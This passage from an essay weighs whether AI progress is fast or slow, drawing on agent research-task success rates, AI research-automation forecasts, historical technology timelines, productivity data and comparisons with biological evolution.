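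A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.54, which makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI cut the time for that half to zero, the overall pace would only double.

### Research tasks done by agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, gives the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed without help:

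| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If success falls with task length as these four figures suggest, the length they could handle grew three- to fivefold, doubling every three to five months. That is close to the recent pace on METR's tasks.

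However, the level is much lower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents had a success rate near 50% on work of two to four hours in October, while Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 50% at 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, and this comparison gives some idea of how much that matters.

The agents' success rate also varied by task: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

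Infobae also reports that the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people, but that they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that Codex had found key insights, and another said that his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

AI labs can do more research without making faster progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers had also been given more computing power. Success rates on real tasks are better evidence of faster progress than the number of experiments or the amount spent, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is better still because it measures the models the work produced.

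### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters have used these measurements to predict when AI will take over AI research. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year.

The group's dates have moved in both directions since then. In December 2025 it moved them later, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated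 programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group had lost confidence in METR's task lengths as a basis for forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows what task length would correspond to fully automated programming, or whether any finite length would. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The biggest change came in November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Simple extrapolations of several trends put the first milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

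METR's assessment influenced the new dates more than any other factor. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. The model may have been badly wrong, or the new estimate may be too high. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.24, and much of the reason for moving the dates disappears.

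## Fast or slow against human history

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is relative to AI's own recent past. The whole history of computing is short compared with human history. The US Army unveiled ENIAC, one of the first electronic digital computers, in February 1946. Someone born that month was 29 when Kurzweil announced his reading machine, 43 when Bell Labs published the zip code network, 66 when AlexNet won its contest, and 80 when Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

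### Computers within one lifetime

Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, argues that this is extraordinarily fast. His timeline in *Technology over the long run* (2023) starts with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and people first control fire 2.4 million years later. If the whole timeline lasted one day, people would control fire at about 5 p.m., start farming five minutes before midnight, start writing about two minutes before midnight, and build ENIAC in the last two seconds. For most of the timeline, people used the same tools all their lives.

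*The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Max Roser, Our World in Data, 2022) begins with Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950, which could find its way out of a maze and remember the route. Seven decades later, a Google language model could explain jokes. The article came out six days after ChatGPT, and Roser's remark that AI could not yet write long, coherent texts was soon out of date.

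The long timeline shows that technology in general has sped up, but not whether AI is fast for a modern invention. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later. GPT-4 also came 66 years after Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957. By this rough comparison, AI has developed about as fast as flight did.

Roser also charts how long AI took to match people on various tests. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade, and later tests only a few years. But he warns in a note that the result depends partly on when researchers started testing. For example, a program beat Karpathy's score on ImageNet's photographs in 2015, five years after the contest began in 2010 but 49 years after researchers at MIT started trying, in 1966, to make computers name objects.

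### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

Schmidhuber's 2006 paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, makes the bolder claim that the intervals between history's main events keep shrinking and reach zero around 2040. Taking a human lifetime as 80 years, Schmidhuber counts back from 2040 by 512 lifetimes, then 256, then 128, and so on, halving the number each time. He finds a turning point near each date, allowing an error of not much more than 10%.

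The table compares his dates with the ones historians and archaeologists usually give. He lists several events for most dates, and the table uses one that fits fairly well. The error is the difference in the number of years before 2040.

| Date from the formula | Event | Usual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,900 BC | People spread from Africa | 50,000 to 70,000 years ago | 20–70% |
| 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow | At least 54,000 years ago | over 160% |
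| 8200 BC | Farming | about 9500 BC | 13% |
| 3100 BC | Writing | about 3300 BC | 4% |
| 520 BC | Greek democracy | 508 BC | under 1% |
| 760 | Printing in China | about 700 | 5% |
| 1400 | Printing in Europe | about 1450 | 8% |
| 1720 | Steam engine | 1712 | 3% |
| 1880 | Cheap electricity | 1882, Edison's New York power station | 1% |
| 1960 | Commercial computers | 1951 | 11% |
| 2000 | World Wide Web | 1990 | 25% |

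Eight of the 11 dates fit. The bow and arrow fits worst, because archaeologists have found much older arrowheads since 2006.

The good fits are less impressive than they look. Each date on the scale is twice as far from 2040 as the next. If an event counts as a fit when its distance from 2040 is within 10% of a date's distance, an event at a random point on the scale has about a 29% chance of fitting. With three events to choose from for each date, the chance that at least one fits is 64%, and with five it is 82%. For 1400, Schmidhuber lists the Mongol empire, Chinese and European voyages, guns, European printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution.

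His next date, 2020, was still in the future. OpenAI published GPT-3 that year, though most histories will probably give more space to the pandemic. The formula then gives turning points in 2030, 2035 and mid-2037, and eventually several a day.

Schmidhuber himself raises the main objection, which is that people may remember the past in less detail the further back it goes, giving the period from two to four lifetimes ago about as much space as the period from four to eight. Suppose that one important event happens every ten years, and that people remember only one each time the distance into the past doubles. They will list events from 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years ago. The gaps between these events halve towards the present, even though important events happen at a constant rate.

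To show how easily this happens, Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. The historian could have concluded that history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber adds that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence, which may have led him to find patterns that suit his wishes.

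Given this objection, the list can't serve as evidence for a date. The objection doesn't refute the broader claim of acceleration, though, because some measures don't depend on memory. Economic historians estimate that output per person in England took from about 1270 to 1700 to double. In the United States, it has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, which doubles it every 35 years. That is a huge acceleration, but the growth rate has stayed near 2% throughout that period, whereas Schmidhuber's pattern would require it to keep rising.

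### Vision in a summer

People who think AI progress has been slow often point to its founders' expectations. In July 1966 Seymour Papert, later a co-author of *Perceptrons*, wrote a plan for MIT's Summer Vision Project. It asked students to build "a significant part of a visual system", though researchers often retell it as an attempt to solve vision in one summer. The final goal was a program that named objects by matching them with a list of known ones. The program was to handle balls and bricks on a plain background in July, and cups and tools on a cluttered one in August. AlexNet named objects in ordinary photographs in 2012, 46 years after Papert's plan.

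The disappointment also comes partly from what people count as AI. Once a program can do a task reliably, people tend to stop calling it AI, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Lighthill's 1973 survey of AI covered the reading of printed characters, yet few people who search a scanned document today would say they are using AI.

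The habit hides progress. Suppose researchers keep a list of ten unsolved tasks, and every five years they solve one and replace it with a harder one. After 50 years they have solved ten tasks, but the list still has ten on it. Anyone who judges the field by the list will think it has made no progress. The latest results will also seem more sudden to them than they were, because they have forgotten that neural networks were reading millions of cheques in the 1990s.

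Sometimes people have a good reason to lower their opinion of a solved task. In 1958 Newell, Simon and a colleague wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the world champion without being able to do anything else. Chess had turned out to require less general intelligence than the people who studied it had believed, so thinking less of the achievement was not an arbitrary change of standards.

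### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Schmidhuber (2007) writes in an essay titled *2006* that failed prophecies of human-level AI discredited some of the field's research in the 1960s and 1970s. Niklaus Wirth, who created the programming language Pascal, compared AI to astrology. But forecasters have also been far too cautious:

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer becomes chess champion | by 1967 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 |
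| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a person can do | by 1985 | Still not true in 2026 |
| Reddy, 1976: a $20,000 system for speech without pauses | by 1986 | Dragon's dictation software, 1997, for far less |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997: a computer beats the best Go players | perhaps in 100 years or more | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2016 survey: AI routinely proves theorems worthy of top journals | about 2060 | AI proves several famous conjectures, 2026 |
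| Professional forecasters, 2021: best score on a test of competition mathematics by mid-2022 | 13% | 50% |

The survey question also required AI to come up with the theorems, so AI may not have fully met the condition, but the median answer still looks decades too late.

The early forecasts in this table were too optimistic and the later ones too pessimistic, but the table is not a fair sample because people remember forecasts that failed badly. The 2021 forecasters, recruited by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, also predicted three other scores. They expected 57% on MMLU, a broad exam, and the best model got 67.5%. They were nearly right about recognizing actions in videos. They expected 70% on images altered to fool a network, but the best program reached only 67%.

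In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took a more systematic approach, collecting 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala also looked for a tendency among forecasters to place the event just before their own deaths, as Schmidhuber feared he was doing, but found none.

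Social effects have been no easier to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but this had not happened on the predicted scale. Few foresaw the harm to some users of companion chatbots.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who answered Sutton's essay, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that they held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. These are some of the predictions, with his assessments from the middle of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*:

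| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | Waymo in five major cities in 2025, ten planned for 2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
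| A robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house | not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | not before 2048 | Open |

The scorecard is good evidence against the people Brooks was arguing with, who expected driverless cars everywhere by the early 2020s. It is weaker evidence on whether AI progress is slow, because most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, and these fail only if the technology comes early. A prediction of "not before 2100" for each of these items except the first would have been just as accurate so far.

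The first row is more informative because its prediction could have been wrong in either direction. Brooks got it right. He had also said that researchers must already have published the key paper, and Google had published the transformer paper in 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

Most of the other predictions concern cars, robots and rockets, which need factories, permits and safe operation around people. Even there he missed one case of rapid growth, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times when he made his list and 582 times by January 2026. The list has little on mathematics or programming, where AI has moved fastest.

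### Electricity in the factory

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The paper distinguishes between methods, applications and adoption. Methods, such as a new language model, can improve in months. Applications are the products that developers build with these methods, and they need testing, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Adoption by people and companies requires new habits, training and sometimes new laws.

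One of their examples is a program from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

The comparison with electricity rests largely on a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. These are the main dates for American factories:

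| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Edison opens a power station in New York |
| 1899 | Electric motors provide under 5% of the power that drives factory machines |
| about 1920 | They provide about half |
| 1920s | Productivity growth in manufacturing rises by about 5 percentage points a year |

David credits the spread of electric motors with about half of that rise, which came some 40 years after the power station.

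The delay came from how factories were built. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, describes how older factories ran on a large central engine, with belts carrying its power to every machine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in a cheaper single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a factory that still worked. Rinehart, following David, dates the change to after 1914–17. David attributes it to a large fall in the price of power from utilities in those years.

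Software spreads more easily than motors because a company can start using a language model in an afternoon without rebuilding anything. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI (programs that produce text or images). Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost much more than a chatbot and that most people rarely used chatbots. Narayanan notes in slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, the gain for the whole economy would be between 0.1 and 0.9%.

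These figures predate the agents of 2026, which can work for hours unattended, so the share has probably risen. Results from company surveys vary widely. In March 2026 the US Census Bureau found that about 17% of firms used AI, while the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, in which nearly all firms are small.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, finds that slow timelines depend most on the assumption that developers can't create very advanced AI in the laboratory alone. If AI has to learn from real use in hospitals and law firms, it can improve only as fast as they adopt it. This is plausible for medicine, but it is a weaker objection to fast progress in AI research itself, because AI companies can be the first to use their own systems. OpenAI's researchers, for example, don't need a regulator's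 approval to give an agent a task.

### Productivity figures to late 2026

If AI were already changing the economy as electricity did in the 1920s, workers should be producing more per hour. The growth figure for the year to the third quarter of 2026 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the other recent figures below come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 1995–2004 figure is inferred from Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), which puts growth in the 2010s at roughly half the 1995–2004 rate.

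| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | about 3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as a yearly rate | 3.6% |

Growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, but AI is only one possible cause. The average since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT, and growth in the latest full year was no higher than that average. The 3.6% figure is higher, but it covers a single quarter, and quarterly figures vary a lot. Growth in the previous quarter was 2.1%.

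The economist Erik Brynjolfsson reads the figures more hopefully. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thinks growth roughly doubled in 2025 and the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this view, companies first spend time reorganizing, which the statistics don't count as output. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units an hour, and five of them stop to redesign the work around AI. Output drops to 95. If the redesign makes everyone 10% more productive and the five return, output rises to 110. Measured output first falls 5% and then grows about 16%, although the true gain is 10%.

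Brynjolfsson has put money on productivity growth averaging over 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, in a bet with the economist Robert Gordon described in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged 2.2% so far, so he will lose only if it averages less than about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. Winning the bet wouldn't prove that AI caused the growth.

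Total factor productivity gives little support to his view. It leaves out the contributions of extra labor and equipment, so it tracks better technology and organization more closely than output per hour, which also rises when companies buy more equipment or work their staff harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that also corrects for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. That version grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. A year is a short period for such a noisy measure, and a J-curve would hold it down too. But because the J-curve theory fits both rising and flat productivity, it is hard to test until the gains it predicts arrive.

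Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI are "debatable and not large". He finds a bigger effect from the money going into AI. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports that he puts the boom's contribution to US growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, even though about 75% of data center investment goes on imports. This growth comes from spending on AI and spending by people whose shares have risen, so it would occur even if AI helped nobody work faster. Jared Bernstein, another former White House economist, thinks the boom is probably a bubble, but in Krugman (2026), *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman*, he expects AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps even transformationally.

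Small gains by 2026 don't rule out large ones later. In *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, Bove (2026) recalls Robert Solow's quip from the 1980s that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom of 1995–2004 began eight years after he made it. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and electricity had not measurably benefited factories four years after Edison opened his power station.

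### Ideas, test scores, products and the economy

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from timing different things. Brooks gives typical figures in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and then improvements may arrive every six months. Software usually takes another 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. A technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. Excitement in the press is separate from these stages and can come and go within a year or two.

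| Technology | Early idea or demonstration | Wide use | Clear effect on US productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 1880s | about 1920 | 1920s |
| Computers | 1940s | 1980s | 1995–2004 |
| Self-driving cars | 1980s | A few US cities by 2026 | None yet |
| Neural language models | 2003 | From 2022 | Debatable in 2026 |

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a demonstration into a product. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, but one dropped him off in the wrong place.

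When a reader asked Brooks whether these periods were getting shorter, he replied that people in every earlier boom had thought so too. He is too quick to dismiss the question, because language models reached a large share of the public far sooner than his 20 years for software. This faster spread hasn't yet produced a faster effect on the economy. His 50 years for that effect is somewhat long, since electricity took about 40 and the computer took roughly 45 from the first commercial machines.

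Radiology shows how much faster AI can advance than a profession changes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would read scans better than they did within five years. A year later a Stanford group reported a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

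## Fast or slow against biological evolution

Radiologists read scans with eyes and brains that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. These are approximate dates for the main steps from the first eyes to the first readers:

| Step | Approximate date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First eyes | More than 520 million years ago | Fossil trilobites with compound eyes |
| First vertebrates | 518 million years ago | Small jawless fish from Chengjiang, China |
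| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Bones from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco, dated by Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues in 2017 |
| Spoken language | At least 135,000 years ago | Indirect |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | Clay tablets from Mesopotamia |

The date for language is the least certain because speech leaves no fossils. In 2025 Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues reasoned that every human population has language, so the ability must be older than the first split between living populations. Genetic studies put that split at about 135,000 years ago. Other estimates for language range from under 100,000 years to more than 500,000.

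The Bell Labs network read zip codes in 1989, and 37 years later AI was proving famous conjectures. Evolution took about 500 million years to get from early eyes to people who could do both. By this simple measure, machines advanced about 13.5 million times as fast. Starting from Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 would roughly halve the ratio.

### Moravec's ladder from insect to human

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon got a similar figure from different data. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, compared the number of neurons in the largest brains of each period with the number of bits in the memory of large computers:

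| Neurons or bits | Animals | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Worms, 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| 100,000 | First fish, 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| A few million | Amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| Several billion | Early primates, less than 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| Tens of billions | Apes, 30 million years ago | 2000 |

The animals took 540 million years to get from the top row to the bottom one, and the computers took 60 years, so the computers were 9 million times as fast. Moravec rounded this to ten million. His date for the first fish is about 50 million years too recent, but this hardly affects the result. He admits that matching one neuron to one bit is arbitrary, though a different match would move all the computer dates together and leave the rate unchanged. A bigger weakness is that the table compares sizes, and a computer doesn't become more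 intelligent just because it has more memory.

Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, repeated the comparison using behavior. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, robots would need another 35 years, until about 2038, to match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry.

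To work out how much computing power each stage would need, Moravec started with the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought scientists understood best. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation:

- The retina checks about a million points for edges and motion, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
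- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec applied the same scale to other animals and forecast when robots would reach each level:

| Level | MIPS | Moravec's date for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 | Early 1990s |
| Guppy | 1,000 | About 2000 |
| Lizard | 5,000 to 10,000 | About 2001, later 2010, later 2020 |
| Mouse | 100,000 to 300,000 | By about 2033 |
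| Monkey | 5 million | |
| Human | 100 million | 2040, later "before 2050" |

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach the human level by about 2030. In January 2025, Nvidia released a $2,000 graphics card that performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or slightly more than 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. Wiley estimated on a personal website that desktop computers had passed 10,000 MIPS, the lizard level, by 2008.

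Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected ten more years of hardware progress to make reptile-like robots possible. *Rise of the Robots*, his Scientific American article, promised lizard-like robots by 2010 that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2003 he moved the date to 2020. Robot vacuum cleaners have sold well, but in 2026 no robot on the market does all of these chores reliably in an ordinary home. Robots succeed at about 12% of real household tasks, while leading models match or beat people on doctoral-level science questions, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by ScienceBlog (2026). Computers have reached the power that Moravec assigned to a lizard, but robots still can't get around as well as one.

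### Digits before cats

Animals have had to recognize one another for hundreds of millions of years, and people have read for about 5,300. Machines learned these skills in the opposite order. By 1989 the zip code network was choosing correctly among ten digits 95% of the time. In 2007 Microsoft researchers still thought telling cats from dogs was so hard for computers that websites could keep out automated programs by asking visitors to pick out the cats among 12 photographs. A year later Philippe Golle wrote a program that classified 83% of single photographs correctly, which gave it about a 10% chance of getting all 12 right. Programs became reliable at this task only with large convolutional networks, one of which won a 2014 contest by classifying 98.9% of photographs from the same collection correctly.

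In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at checkers and intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation is that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has improved them for hundreds of millions of years, while arithmetic is so recent that the brain does it very badly, using tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Early computers seemed brilliant because people compared them with the brain at arithmetic. If someone could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion a second, a million times as many as the 1-MIPS computers that robotics researchers used until about 1990.

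The explanation works for arithmetic but does not predict the order of later advances well. Language is far younger than vision, yet programs named objects in photographs about ten years before they could hold a conversation. Digits were probably easier to recognize than cats because people designed them to be easy to tell apart, there are only ten of them, and each fitted on a grid of 256 pixels.

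The supply of training data also mattered. The web holds trillions of words but no comparable record of the forces and movements involved in picking up a cup. This may be why Moravec got the order wrong. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he called it a "giant mistake" to seek full intelligence in "the conscious surface of human thought". He expected robots to develop from the bottom up, as animals had. Language models instead learned mostly from text, which is largely a record of that conscious surface, and they proved theorems while robots still struggled with housework. But Moravec also wrote that intelligence would take trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and language models needed both.

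### What the years leave out

A ratio of years treats all 500 million years as work on the same problem, but evolution can improve an organ much faster when selection favors it. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would take to become an eye with a lens if each small improvement gave a slight advantage. Their deliberately pessimistic answer was about 364,000 generations, or 364,000 years for a small animal that breeds once a year. Compared with that, 37 years is about 10,000 times as fast instead of 13.5 million. (Their model covers the eye's optics but not the brain that interprets the image.)

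Natural selection also isn't directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a better brain uses more energy and can take longer to mature, and that animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Engineers can make intelligence the goal and set steadily harder tests.

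Engineers could also study brains that had already evolved. The design of the zip code network, for example, came partly from studies of the cat's visual system. Language models depend even more on the results of evolution, because they train on text written by people. Their training therefore doesn't repeat the process that produced animals able to write.

### Counting computation instead of years

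The comparison of years also leaves out the amount of searching. Evolution tried out enormous numbers of animals at the same time, while AI researchers could train only a few networks. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its six estimates of the training compute required, the evolution anchor, assumes that researchers will need about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her figures:

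- time since the first neurons: about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds
- animals alive at any moment: about 10<sup>21</sup>, most of them tiny worms
- operations per animal per second: about 10<sup>4</sup>
- total: 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> operations

Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which all these animals together would perform in two seconds. The anchor is about 5 quadrillion times as large. AI looks even more impressive when measured in computation than in years, though GPT-4 had human text to learn from and still fell short of people in many ways.

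Cotra's total leaves out the animals' environment. Sempere objects that a program re-running evolution would have to simulate that environment as well as the animals' neurons, because neurons respond to what happens around them. How much computation this adds depends on the detail required. The video game *Minecraft* runs on about 500 billion operations a second, which would be a negligible addition, but simulating a realistic planet could take many times more computation than simulating the brains.

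Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected other estimates and made two of their own, which start from the energy that Earth has received from the sun and ask how much computation it could have powered:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of the human brain | 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
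| Cotra: all animal brains | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Sunlight, at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10<sup>60</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012. They assumed 10<sup>25</sup> neurons in the world's animals and a billion years of evolution, which gives between 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations, depending on how detailed a model each neuron needs. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said her model's overall estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

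### If evolution was lucky

All these figures describe one planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that such intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Even then, anyone who asked how hard it had been would live on a planet where it had happened, so human existence can't simply count as evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. If intelligence is hard to produce, a full account of evolution's search would have to include all the planets where it failed, and Earth's 500 million years would show only how long the search took on one lucky planet.

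Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to theories under which more observers like us exist. There would be far more such observers if intelligence evolved easily, so under this assumption it is overwhelmingly likely that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who do exist. Every one of those observers finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it was easy or hard, so the finding is not evidence either way.

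Under the second rule, Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that observers would not necessarily find. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, since the last common ancestor of the two was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. People could have existed without any of these animals, so their intelligence suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain doesn't take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the step from a crow's abilities to a person's, or about the origin of nervous systems, which all these animals inherited.

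The timing of human evolution is consistent with a few lucky steps, but not with hundreds. Suppose intelligence required several very unlikely steps in a fixed order. On the rare planets where all of them happened in time, the chance that they were complete by a given fraction of the habitable period is that fraction raised to the power of the number of steps. People appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, after 4.4 of 5.5 billion years. With seven steps, intelligence would have appeared that early on only 21% of those planets (0.8<sup>7</sup>), and with 20 steps on only about 1%. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one such step happened in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

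### Yudkowsky's objection

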